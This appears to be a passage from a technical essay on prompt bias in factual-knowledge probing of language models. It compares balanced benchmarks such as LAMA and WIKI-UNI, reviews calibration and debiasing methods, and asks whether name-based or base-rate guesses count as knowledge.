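The most serious objection to balanced tests is that real questions are not evenly spread. If most of the people that users ask about were born in a few large cities, a preference for those cities will make a model right more often when it is unsure. That preference does not raise the model's score on a balanced test. Such a test is good for measuring how much a model gets from the subject, but it poorly predicts how often users will receive correct answers.

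Christoph and colleagues' results show how strongly the mix of questions can affect a score. Their best model, with 360 million parameters, got 32.7% right on facts that matched fewer than 1,024 training sentences and 85.4% on more frequent ones. Its overall score of 34.4% implies that only about 3% of the questions were about frequent facts. If half the questions had been about frequent facts, the model would have scored 59%.

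This doesn't justify LAMA's skewed answers, because hardly anyone asks a language model about islets near Antarctica. A realistic skew has to come from a record of what people ask, or at least from evidence about how often each case occurs.

Test designers can balance the answers while leaving a test uneven in other respects. Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, tested whether models can find security flaws in code. They left the number of functions per programming language uneven, from 5,468 in JavaScript to 427 in C#, to reflect how often flaws turn up in open-source projects. But they included each function both before and after its repair, so almost exactly half of the functions are vulnerable.

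Because the test is evenly split, always answering "vulnerable" scores only about 50%, clearly below the best model's 72%. But that 72% is weak evidence of how useful the model would be on ordinary code, where most functions presumably have no known flaw. If 10 functions in 1,000 were vulnerable and the model were right 72% of the time on both kinds, it would find about seven of the flaws and raise about 277 false alarms.

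A test with enough questions per label can serve both purposes. Let $a(y)$ be the model's accuracy on questions whose answer is $y$, and let $w(y)$ be how often $y$ is the answer in actual use. Then the expected accuracy in use is

$$\sum_y w(y)\,a(y).$$

With equal weights, the same sum gives the balanced score, so evaluators could collect one set of questions and report both figures. Beside the realistic figure, they would need to report the score from always giving the best single answer, $\max_y w(y)$, because a skewed test rewards that strategy again. They would also need far more questions than BEAR has. Most of BEAR's relations have six or seven questions per answer, so a single lucky guess changes $a(y)$ by about 15 points, and if that answer is common in actual use, most of the error carries over into the total.

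## Removing the prompt's preference from the answers

Balancing a test limits what a preference for one label can earn, but someone has to build a new test. Debiasing keeps the questions and corrects the model's output instead. Xu and colleagues do this by comparing two runs of the model, one with the subject and one without:

1. Run the full query, such as "Albanians is affiliated with the ... religion", and save the vector that the model's final layer produces at the blank. Call it $v_x$.
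2. Run the prompt-only query, with a mask token in place of "Albanians", and save the vector at the same blank. Call it $v_0$.
3. Subtract the second vector from the first.
4. Pass the difference through the model's output layer, which turns a vector into a score for each token, and take the candidate label with the highest score.

The choice of layer matters because only a linear step separates the final layer from the scores. The output layer gives label $y$ the score $s_x(y) = w_y \cdot v_x + c_y$, where $w_y$ is the label's own vector and $c_y$ is a fixed number. Decoding the difference therefore gives

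$$w_y \cdot (v_x - v_0) + c_y = s_x(y) - s_0(y) + c_y.$$

A model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its scores, so a difference between two scores is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. With $b(y)$ as the probability in the prompt-only query,

$$s_x(y) - s_0(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{b(y)} + \text{constant},$$

and the constant is the same for every label. The method therefore does almost the same as dividing each label's probability by its prompt-only probability. The match is only approximate for BERT because of the leftover $c_y$, and it would be exact for a model whose output layer has no such term. Subtracting vectors from an earlier layer would not have this simple meaning, since non-linear steps would follow.

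BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% in the prompt-only query and also answers "Christian" for Albanians. The other numbers in this table are invented to show how the correction can change that answer:

| Label | Without subject | With "Albanians" | Ratio | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 6% |
| Muslim | 4% | 34% | 8.5 | 76% |
| Hindu | 3% | 3% | 1.0 | 9% |
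| Buddhist | 3% | 3% | 1.0 | 9% |

Adding the subject "Albanians" to the prompt lowers the probability of "Christian" by a third and makes "Muslim" more than eight times as probable, though "Christian" is still the most probable label. Correcting for the prompt's preference changes the answer to "Muslim", which is the correct answer in LAMA.

In Xu and colleagues' other examples, the correction changes the answer for Afghanistan from "Christian" to "Islam", the developer of iChat from Intel to Apple, and the position of the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask from forward to goaltender. They chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they are weak evidence of how often it helps.

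### When an uninformative input carries information

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had already corrected GPT-3's answers in a similar way. They replaced the test question with "N/A" but kept the solved examples that their prompts often contained. After one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for the real question by its probability for an input like "N/A". Because the examples stay in the prompt, the method can remove a preference caused by them as well as one caused by the wording. For tasks where the answer can be any token, they found that subtracting the probabilities worked better.

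The result depends on which uninformative input the tester picks. On a test of film reviews with one solved example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction. It rose to 69.1% when the input was "the", to 74.2% with "N/A" and to 79.4% with "the man". Zhao and colleagues averaged the outputs for "N/A", a mask token and an empty string, which gave an accuracy of 79.0%.

Even "N/A" can favour a label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that using "N/A" to correct GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, made it lean towards "positive" on sentiment tests. Presumably "N/A" reads as slightly negative, so dividing by the model's output for "N/A" penalises the negative label for every real review.

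Their alternative, domain-context calibration, uses random words from the test's own texts. It builds 20 strings of these words, each as long as an average text, and averages the model's outputs. On a set of tweets labelled as hateful or neutral, GPT-J favoured neither label when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when given random words from the tweets, although the two labels were almost equally common. On three tests made of tweets, with no solved examples, GPT-J's average macro F1 was 56.0 without correction, 30.9 after contextual calibration and 65.9 after domain-context calibration.

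Random words and placeholders like "N/A" also cause trouble when the model must compare two parts of a question. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, give the example of QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If "N/A" replaces both, the two texts are identical, and the model tends to answer that they match. This tendency comes from the placeholder, so it is a poor estimate of the model's preference on real questions. Random words used in both places can also happen to be related.

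Zhou and colleagues avoid placeholders altogether. Their batch calibration averages each label's score over a set of real questions and subtracts the average from the label's score on each one:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \left[ s_i(y) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j(y) \right].$$

About ten questions are enough for a usable estimate, and nobody needs to know their answers. These are the accuracies for PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of a 2023 Google model, with one solved example in the prompt:

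| Correction | QNLI | Average of 13 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 66.2% |
| Contextual ("N/A") | 56.9% | 62.4% |
| Domain-context (random words) | 65.6% | 65.0% |
| Batch (real questions) | 82.5% | 74.4% |

All three corrections raised the average for the larger PaLM 2-L, and batch calibration again raised it most, from 75.2% to 81.1%.

Batch calibration has a weakness because its average over real questions reflects what the model knows as well as the prompt's preference. Suppose 60% of the people in a test were born in Paris, 20% in London, 15% in Rome and 5% in Vienna, and a model gives the right city a probability of 97% for nearly everyone. Its average probability for Paris is high because Paris is usually right. If it gives Paris 70% for one person and the other cities 10% each, batch calibration changes the answer from Paris to Vienna, the rarest birthplace of the four.

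Another option is to match the model's answers to a uniform prior. The tester chooses a weight $\alpha(y)$ for each label so that the corrected probabilities average $1/k$ over the $m$ questions:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\alpha(y)\,p_i(y)}{\sum_z \alpha(z)\,p_i(z)} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

This guarantees an even average after the correction, but in the birthplace example it would also change correct answers of "Paris" to wrong ones.

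### Checking whether the preference is gone

The prompt-only query can't be used to check Xu and colleagues' correction. Without a subject, the two vectors are identical and their difference is zero. The query would therefore show no preference from the prompt even if the method worked badly on real questions.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, therefore measured the label preferences that remained on real questions, using 279 tests and ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families. Their first measure is the distance between a uniform distribution and the model's average output, with each correct label weighted equally. The second is the spread of the model's accuracy across labels, divided by its overall accuracy, so a model that gets 90% of the "yes" questions and 10% of the "no" questions right on an evenly split test scores 0.8. Models that had not been trained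 to follow instructions averaged around 0.9 on the second measure with at most two solved examples in the prompt, and adding more examples lowered this to about 0.4.

Contextual calibration brought little or no gain in accuracy in these tests, and it made the preferences of instruction-trained models considerably stronger. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but it mostly failed for instruction-trained models given eight or more. Fine-tuning on 16 examples raised accuracy much more than either calibration method and evened out accuracy across labels. But it also moved the average output further from uniform, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a correction has removed the preference.

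### Evening out the preference during tuning

Automatically tuned prompts get much of their bias from skewed tuning data, so another approach is to try to prevent it during tuning. Wang and colleagues' method, MeCoD, adds two terms to the loss that prompt tuning minimises. The first rewards an even output distribution, measured by entropy, when the subject is masked. The second applies when the subject is present, and moves the model's vector at the blank towards the vector of the correct answer and away from those of the favoured labels.

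One of their examples is the developer of the B-17 Flying Fortress. BERT with an ordinary tuned prompt answered "Atari". The scores for three of the candidates show why:

| Label | With subject | Without subject | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 13.79 | 11.85 | 1.94 |
| Boeing | 12.98 | 7.07 | 5.91 |
| IBM | 12.66 | 11.85 | 0.81 |

Subtracting the scores would put Boeing well ahead of the other two. MeCoD reached the same result by changing the prompt, after which Boeing scored 13.50 and Atari 11.72 with the subject present.

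Across all relations, MeCoD raised the entropy of BERT-base's prompt-only output from 1.75 to 2.14, slightly above the 2.08 of LAMA's manual prompts. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 50.4% on LAMA and from 22.3% to 22.9% on WIKI-UNI, the dataset with evenly spread answers. The gains are small, and some of them may come from additional tuning, since MeCoD starts from an already tuned prompt.

The rise in accuracy on LAMA is odd, because if the prompt's preference had been inflating scores there, removing it should have lowered them. A possible explanation is that MeCoD rewards an even output only for masked subjects. For real subjects, the tuning data still rewards common labels, so a prompt can look neutral in the prompt-only query but still favour those labels when the sentence contains a name.

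*UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) tunes adapters, which are small extra layers inside the model, and leaves the prompt's wording unchanged. It also rewards the model for even predictions of the answer when the subject is masked, and of the subject when the answer is masked. To make the model depend less on one wording, it combines the outputs for the plain prompt and for versions that begin with "It is true that" and "It is false that", giving the last two opposite weights.

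Yang and colleagues show that skewed tuning data causes the same problem wherever the tuning takes place. Always giving the label that the prompt-only query favours scored 5.2% on LAMA with an untuned model, 15.9% after prompt tuning, 12.8% after ordinary adapter tuning and 13.1% after fine-tuning the whole model. Adapter tuning and fine-tuning also change the model, so a correct answer may come from facts in the tuning data, and the score no longer describes the original model.

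### Scores before and after the subtraction

Xu and colleagues applied their subtraction to four kinds of prompt with BERT-base and two with Llama 2 7B. Llama's answers are often several tokens long, so the researchers repeated the subtraction for each new token, adding the tokens generated so far to the prompt-only query.

| Model and prompts | LAMA before | LAMA after | WIKI-UNI before | WIKI-UNI after |
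|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, manual | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| BERT-base, LPAQA | 38.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| BERT-base, AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| BERT-base, OptiPrompt | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, manual | 51.9% | 48.4% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, LPAQA | 49.2% | 48.0% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

(Their paper also gives 49.4% for OptiPrompt on LAMA before the correction.)

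Every score fell on LAMA and rose on WIKI-UNI. The same happened with BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. On LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA without helpful names, BERT-base lost between 4.7 and 16.7 points. Llama 2 lost less on LAMA than BERT-base did with the same kinds of prompt, but gained about as much on WIKI-UNI.

The correction also removed most of the differences between prompts. On LAMA with BERT-base, it cut OptiPrompt's lead over the manual prompts from 12.6 points to 1.7. But OptiPrompt still led by 6.4 points with BERT-large after the correction, and by 2.2 points on WIKI-UNI. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that prompts with higher scores mainly fit the test data better is therefore too strong for OptiPrompt.

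A correction of this kind can raise scores on LAMA as well as lower them. When the prompt had no solved examples, contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 23.5% to 30.1%, and that of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 14.0% to 22.7%. With eight examples, it made almost no difference to either. Zhao and colleagues let the model answer with any token, whereas Xu and colleagues restricted answers to labels of the right type. Much of GPT-3's gain may therefore come from suppressing common words that could not be right. Solved examples already show the model what type of answer to give, which would explain why the gain almost disappeared when they were included.

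### Did LAMA's scores lose only undeserved points?

Xu and colleagues interpret the drops in LAMA scores as the loss of points that came from the prompt's preference. They looked at the questions that BERT got right before the correction and wrong after it. With AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, the prompt favoured the correct answer in up to about 90% of these questions, meaning that the answer's probability in the prompt-only query was above $1/k$.

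This is what one would expect if the lost answers had been lucky guesses. But the arithmetic of the correction produces much the same pattern when the model knew the answers. Suppose that the correct label $y$ ranks first before the correction and that another label $z$ overtakes it. Then $p(y) > p(z)$, but $p(y)/b(y) < p(z)/b(z)$. Together, these give

$$1 < \frac{p(y)}{p(z)} < \frac{b(y)}{b(z)}.$$

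If we ignore the small effect of $c_y$, the prompt must therefore have favoured every lost answer over its replacement. Lost answers will be concentrated among favoured labels whether those answers came from luck or knowledge.

The religion prompt shows how the correction can discard a good answer. Suppose that for a Christian group the model gives "Christian" 92%, "Hindu" 3.4%, "Muslim" 3% and "Buddhist" 1.6%. Compared with the prompt-only query in the table above, adding the subject has raised "Christian" from 90% to 92%, a factor of 1.02, and "Hindu" from 3% to 3.4%, a factor of 1.13. The corrected answer is therefore "Hindu", even though the subject made the right answer more probable. A label that starts at 90% can never rise by more than a factor of 1.11, so a tiny increase in a rare label's probability is enough to beat it.

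The second column gives the share of LAMA's questions to which the prompt's single favoured label is the correct answer, which is the most that label could have added to BERT-base's score. The third column gives the fall in that score for comparison.

| Prompts | Favoured label is correct | Fall after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.2% | 4.7 points |
| LPAQA | 6.4% | 7.1 points |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5% | 10.5 points |
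| OptiPrompt | 16.5% | 15.6 points |

With LPAQA's prompts, the score fell by more than BERT could have gained from questions whose answers were the favoured labels, even if it had got them all right. The other falls are fairly close to that maximum. The falls are net figures, so if the correction fixed some wrong answers on LAMA, as it did on WIKI-UNI, it must have made more right answers wrong than the table shows.

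So the correction must have removed correct answers other than the top favourite, at least with LPAQA. Some of these could have been correct by luck, since a prompt can favour several labels. The model probably used the subject to choose others. For example, with OptiPrompt on the religion relation, BERT-base gave the majority label far more often when that label was correct than when it was wrong. A correction that removes this label from many subjects is likely to discard some of the model's information about them.

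Xu and colleagues also tested the correction after deleting the questions whose answers a prompt favoured most. As they deleted more, the correction went from lowering scores on LAMA to raising them. When they removed the 32 most favoured answers, 47% of the questions remained, and the correction raised BERT-base's score with LPAQA's prompts by 10.8 points.

Part of this gain is built into the comparison, because the removed labels are now always wrong and the correction always helps the correct label against them. The correction can do harm only by promoting a label that the prompt favours even less than the correct one. Banning the 32 labels would also help on these questions, so testing such a ban would have helped show whether the correction does anything more.

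### Why the gains on WIKI-UNI are better evidence

On LAMA, the correction can remove lucky guesses, bring out information that the prompt's preference had hidden, and discard correct answers that the model had good reason to give. These effects can occur together, and the overall change in the score doesn't separate them.

Luck matters far less on WIKI-UNI, where an answer that ignores the subject scores at most about 1.7% on average, whichever label it is. Replacing one set of such answers with another could therefore add no more than about 1.7 points. The correction added 2.6 to 4.6 points for BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, each tested with four kinds of prompt, and 4.4 and 4.5 points for Llama 2, so the corrected answers must depend on the subject more usefully than the original ones did.

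The gains from removing the prompt's preference show that prompt bias makes models give wrong answers when they have information pointing to the right one. That information may not be knowledge of the tested fact. WIKI-UNI still contains people whose names suggest where they come from, so a preference for "London" could override a guess based on an Italian name as well as a remembered birthplace.

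They don't show that the corrected model would be more accurate elsewhere. WIKI-UNI's answers are evenly spread, which is exactly what the correction assumes.

### The cost of assuming an even spread

Suppose that a model's output is proportional to its prompt bias $b(y)$ multiplied by a factor for the evidence in the subject. Dividing by $b(y)$ leaves only the evidence. The best answer then also depends on how often each label is correct where the model is in use. If that share is $w(y)$, the model should answer

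$$\arg\max_y \; w(y)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{b(y)}.$$

Xu and colleagues' correction is the special case in which $w$ is the same for every label. If the prompt bias matches $w$, the two cancel and the uncorrected answer is already the best.

The difference is largest when the evidence is weak. Take the four cities again, and suppose that a person's name makes London 1.2 times as probable as it would otherwise be relative to the other cities. This is what each answer would achieve on people with such names:

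| How common the cities are | Chance that "Paris" is right | Chance that "London" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Paris 60%, London 20%, Rome 15%, Vienna 5% | 58% | 23% |
| 25% each | 24% | 29% |

With a correction that assumes an even spread, the model answers "London" in both cases. This gains five points where the cities are equally common and loses 35 where they are not. That loss doesn't make LAMA's uncorrected scores trustworthy, because a model can get credit for guessing "Paris" without knowing anything about the person. But an accurate prior is worth keeping when the goal is to get as many right answers as possible about real people.

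One compromise is to learn how strongly to correct. Zhou and colleagues multiply the term they subtract by a number $\gamma$, which they choose by trying values between −5 and 5 on labelled examples. At 0 there is no correction, at 1 it is complete, and below 0 the preference becomes stronger. Tuning $\gamma$ raised PaLM 2-S's average over the 13 tests from 74.3% to 75.3%. But it would be a poor choice for knowledge probing on LAMA, where uncorrected scores are higher than fully corrected ones, because a search for the highest accuracy would tend to keep the preference the tester wanted to remove.

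A correction from 2026 has a similar difficulty. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, found that models answering multiple-choice questions tend to pick well-known names. They measure how well known an option is by the number of views its Wikipedia page gets, scaled so that the most popular option in each question has a popularity of 1. Their method, PopDebias, multiplies the probability of option $i$ by

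$$1 - \lambda \cdot \text{popularity}_i$$

and rescales the results. A small statistical model predicts the strength $\lambda$ for each question from the model's confidence and the popularity of the options. The researchers fit it on about a tenth of the questions, for which it has the correct answers.

They tested 22 models on the same questions with different sets of wrong options. The averages over models and datasets were as follows:

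| Wrong options | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Drawn at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The gain of 32 points comes from questions in which the right answer is always the least popular option. Someone who knew only the popularity figures could score 100% on them by always picking the least popular option. Lowering the probability of popular options moves the model towards that strategy, and if the fitting questions are built the same way, it improves results on them too.

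The result with randomly drawn options is a better guide to ordinary tests, but it still has some of the same problem. In the largest of the four datasets, which supplies more than three quarters of the questions, over half of the right answers have a popularity below 0.1 on the researchers' scale. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to include six to eight well-known names among the 20 wrong answers it wrote for each question. Unpopular options may therefore be right more often than chance, and a correction fitted on such questions can raise scores by exploiting that skew without revealing anything the model knows.

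## Whether a well-placed guess counts as knowledge

Correcting a score for the prompt's preference makes sense only if the answers this removes did not deserve credit, which depends on how the model reached them. For example, a model that correctly gives French as someone's native language may give that answer for everyone, may have based it on a French name, or may have learned that person's native language from text about them.

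Asking the same question about different people helps to distinguish a constant answer, a guess from the name, and a recalled fact. A model that always gives the same answer will give it whoever the question is about. If the model is guessing from the name, it will give the same answer for anyone with a similar name, including people who never existed. A recalled fact is specific to one person, so the model should get it right even when the name suggests a different answer.

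### Hard cases

BERT-base correctly gave French as Jean Marais's language but wrongly gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi. Poerner and colleagues compare the model to a quiz contestant whose second answer makes you doubt that they knew the first. The model made similar mistakes with other French-speaking actors, giving Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

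These errors show that BERT tends to guess from names, but not whether it did so for Marais. BERT may have learned that he spoke French and also associate "Jean" with France, and either would have been enough to produce the right answer. Poerner and colleagues therefore claim only that a right answer about someone with a typical French name is insufficient evidence of knowledge, not that it is a guess.

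They accept a right answer as sufficient evidence of knowledge if neither part of the person's name suggests it. This is too generous, because French is the correct answer to 60% of LAMA's native-language questions. A model that always answers "French" will also be right about French speakers with Italian names.

Guessing sometimes gives the right answer when knowledge leads to a wrong one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Someone who had never heard of the engine would probably have answered correctly by taking "Volvo" from the question.

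A guess about one person can also rest on a fact about another. When Saynova and colleagues prompted GPT-2 XL for the field of an invented person called Nina Schopenhauer, it output "philosophy". That answer presumably came from Arthur Schopenhauer, who was a philosopher.

### Guessing from names without a language model

The naive Bayes classifier of Zhong and colleagues, which got 24.6% of LAMA right, shows how far word counts alone can go. For each label $y$, it starts with the label's share of the tuning facts, $q'(y)$, and multiplies it by a factor for each token $w_i$ in the subject's name:

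$$\text{score}(y) = q'(y)\prod_i P(w_i \mid y), \qquad P(w \mid y) = \frac{n(w,y)+1}{\sum_{w'}\left(n(w',y)+1\right)}.$$

Here $n(w,y)$ counts how often $w$ occurs in the names of subjects whose answer is $y$. Adding 1 prevents a single unseen combination from reducing a label's score to zero.

Suppose that 60% of the people in the tuning data speak French and 5% speak Italian, and that "Daniele" makes up 0.1% of the name tokens for French speakers and 3% for Italian speakers. Multiplying the two shares for each language gives French 0.0006 and Italian 0.0015, so the classifier outputs "Italian". If it used only the share of speakers, it would always output the most common label.

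That constant answer scored 17.3%, so the names added 7.3 points. Two relations, "member of" and manufacturer, account for 2.7 of those points. On manufacturers, the classifier's score rose from 8.9% to 62.0%, because a name like "BMW M Coupe" contains the maker. On the one-to-one relations, where no answer repeats, the classifier scored 0.3%.

If OptiPrompt had only learned to guess from the tuning data, its advantage should be limited to the 10,546 easy facts, which this classifier or two other models fitted to that data could predict. But it beat AutoPrompt by 7.4 points on those and by 6.3 on the 23,493 hard ones. The table gives scores on hard facts only:

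| Relation | Hard facts | Manual | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| citizenship | 749 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 43.1% | 39.0% |
| work location | 696 | 12.2% | 21.6% | 19.1% | 26.7% |
| place of birth | 843 | 14.4% | 14.4% | 12.6% | 14.0% |
| instrument | 706 | 7.5% | 11.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| member of | 86 | 34.9% | 33.7% | 19.8% | 14.0% |
| average of all 41 relations | 23,493 | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

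Guessing from the tuning data therefore doesn't explain all of OptiPrompt's gain, which is uneven across relations. Three relations (religion, continent and citizenship) account for almost 40% of its average lead over the manual prompts on hard facts. The manual prompts scored 3% or less on hard facts in these relations, so better-worded manual prompts might have achieved much of that gain. OptiPrompt did worse than the manual prompts in nine relations.

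A "hard" fact can also be easy to guess. One hard fact is that Apple owns the Apple Store Online, whose name contains the answer. The classifier answered "Germany", while BERT got it right with all four kinds of prompt. The hard set excludes facts that could be guessed from the tuning data, but not those that BERT could already guess from its own training text. A better example of recall is that William Lyon Mackenzie King, a Canadian prime minister, worked in Ottawa. BERT gave this answer only with OptiPrompt. With the other prompts, it answered Canada, London and Montreal.

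Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show which strategy produced a particular answer. BERT could get many of the facts right by giving a common label, by using a word in the subject's name, or by drawing on information it has about the subject.

### Sorting answers by how the model reached them

Saynova and colleagues tried to collect clear examples of each strategy for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They asked about seven relations, each in several wordings, and recorded the model's three most probable answers. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the top three for at least five wordings. They then used filters to detect clues in the subject's name and answers that the prompt favours without a subject. They used the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether the model could have memorised a fact.

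| Kind | How they selected it | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Confident and correct, much-viewed subject, no clue found | Thomas Ong, citizen of Singapore |
| Heuristics | Confident, invented subject, one kind of clue found | Hirashima Hideyoshi, citizen of Japan |
| Guesswork | In the top three for only one wording, little-viewed subject | Sonar Kollektiv, originated in Russia (correct answer: Berlin) |
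| Generic text | Next word of an ordinary Wikipedia sentence, not a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in the singles" |

Only answers in the recall group have to be correct, so the sizes of the groups don't show how many of a model's right answers are guesses. The heuristics group includes both constant answers and guesses from names. The study also leaves out the hardest case, a remembered fact about someone whose name hints at the answer. The filters remove such facts from the recall group, and the heuristics group contains only invented subjects.

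The researchers used these examples to re-examine a well-known result about where models store facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's input so that the model no longer gives its original answer. The method then restores the model's internal states one at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They found that states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, were decisive, and concluded that the model retrieves facts there.

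Saynova and colleagues found this pattern clearly only for exact recall. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no position stood out. But when they mixed recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal numbers, the average showed the original pattern, although two thirds of the examples did not support it. An average over correct answers can therefore look like evidence about recall even when many of the answers are guesses.

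This probably matters for the original data. The filters flagged 510 of GPT-2 XL's 1,209 correct answers in that study's dataset as possibly coming from heuristics, while about 478 looked like exact recall.

In another test, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject to the end of the prompt. The answer's probability fell by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. It rose for answers that the prompt favoured, as expected if the subject had been steering the model away from that answer. It fell only slightly for guesses from names, which is puzzling because such a guess needs the name. Saynova and colleagues say that these small effects need further analysis.

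A small neural network could use causal-tracing patterns to distinguish the four kinds with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, however, it misclassified 52 of 250 recalled answers as heuristics, so it is too unreliable to decide which right answers deserve credit. The patterns may also partly reflect how familiar the subject's name is, rather than whether the model recalled or guessed, because all the heuristics examples have invented subjects and all the recall examples have well-known ones.

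### Definitions of knowledge

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translate five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions for language models. Several rule out lucky guesses, but for different reasons:

- For Crispin Sartwell, knowledge is true belief, and a guess isn't a belief because it doesn't fit into a coherent system of beliefs.
- For Robert Nozick, a guess lacks justification.
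- For Linda Zagzebski, knowledge has to come from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth, and not from an accident.
- For J. L. Austin, knowing something means being able to make correct and relevant assertions about it, so a belief should lead to other correct predictions.
- Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and doesn't analyse it into belief plus something else.

Fierro and colleagues point out that LAMA and most later tests check only whether the model predicts a true answer, not whether it also accepts what follows from that answer. A model that knows which club Lionel Messi plays for should also get his league and country of residence right.

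Such checks can expose a constant answer, because another wording or a related question may favour an answer that contradicts it. They work less well against guesses based on names. A model that takes Jean Marais for a Frenchman because of his name will also guess that he was born in France and held French citizenship, and these answers are consistent with each other. Rewording the prompt doesn't reliably expose such guesses either. GPT-2 XL gave Ukraine as the country of citizenship of Serok Nuvrome, an invented person, in response to six different wordings.

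Gekhman and colleagues propose a definition that is easier to calculate. They compare every correct answer $a$ to a question with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$ and count how often the correct one gets the higher score $S$:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\right],$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs. The model has perfect knowledge of a fact if $K = 1$ for every wording of the question. The score can be the model's probability for the answer, or it can come from a classifier that reads the model's internal states.

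The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions. By this measure, the models' internal states held on average 40% more knowledge than was found with the best score based on their output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Counting the answers a model gives can therefore miss information it has.

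Ranking alone doesn't exclude guesses, though. In the birthplace example, where 60% of people were born in Paris, 20% in London, 15% in Rome and 5% in Vienna, suppose a model ranks the cities in this order for everybody. It gets $K = 1$ for people born in Paris, 2/3 for London, 1/3 for Rome and 0 for Vienna. Its average is 0.78, and it counts as having "perfect knowledge" of 60% of the birthplaces. If the four cities were equally common, its average would be 0.5, the same as for a random order.

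Gekhman and colleagues avoid much of this problem through their choice of questions. They ask about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and leave out relations such as profession, where a model could fall back on common answers. They also removed questions that contain the answer. But even when a relation has many possible answers, one can be correct far more often than the others. In LAMA, one record label is the correct answer to 37.5% of the questions about record labels.

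A comparison with one wrong answer is even weaker evidence of knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that small models ranked the right answer above a random wrong one at least 50% of the time in every category, even where they could hardly ever produce it. Random guessing would also score 50%, so the lowest of these results need not reflect any knowledge. The higher ones could come partly from a preference for well-known names.

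### The case for excluding guesses, and a reply

The argument for excluding guesses from a knowledge score runs as follows:

1. To know that Jean Marais's native language was French, a model needs information about Marais, and its answer must depend on that information.
2. A constant answer depends on nothing about him. A guess from his name depends only on something he shares with every other Jean.
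3. So an answer reached in either way can be right without the model knowing the fact.
4. A test score counts all right answers alike.
5. The score therefore doesn't tell us how many facts the model knows unless the tester removes the guesses.

The first premise is the one to dispute, since someone might say that strong enough statistical evidence amounts to knowledge, whether or not it concerns the individual. But a person with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be almost certain before the draw that they will lose, and we would still hesitate to say that they know it. If we should hesitate, a high chance of being right isn't enough for knowledge.

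The reply is that using base rates is rational. A model that doesn't know a person's native language will be right most often if it gives the most probable one. To do that, it must have learned two kinds of fact about the world: how common each language is and which names go with it. On this view, a test that gives no credit for these facts understates what the model knows. Austin's account comes closest to supporting this, since its standard for a belief is the correct predictions the belief leads to.

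Base rates can be knowledge, but that doesn't justify counting the same one again on every question. "Antarctica" is the correct answer to 705 of LAMA's 975 questions about continents. A model that has learned only this regularity gets 705 points, as many as a model that has learned where 705 different places are. The regularity holds only for the places LAMA includes, not for places in general. And if a tuned prompt supplied it, the model may never have learned it.

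Both sides have a point because they are defending different claims. Guesses should count as evidence that a model answers well on a given distribution of questions, as long as the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, but not as evidence that it knows a particular fact. Suppose 90 of 100 people called Jean are native French speakers. A model that goes by the name will be right about those 90, which may be good enough for sorting a mailing list. It will be wrong about the other ten, and nothing in its answers shows which people they are.

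### Can a language model serve as a knowledge base?

Petroni and colleagues suggested in 2019 that language models might replace databases of facts. Cao and colleagues reject this for masked models such as BERT, while Xu and colleagues defend the potential of language models in general.

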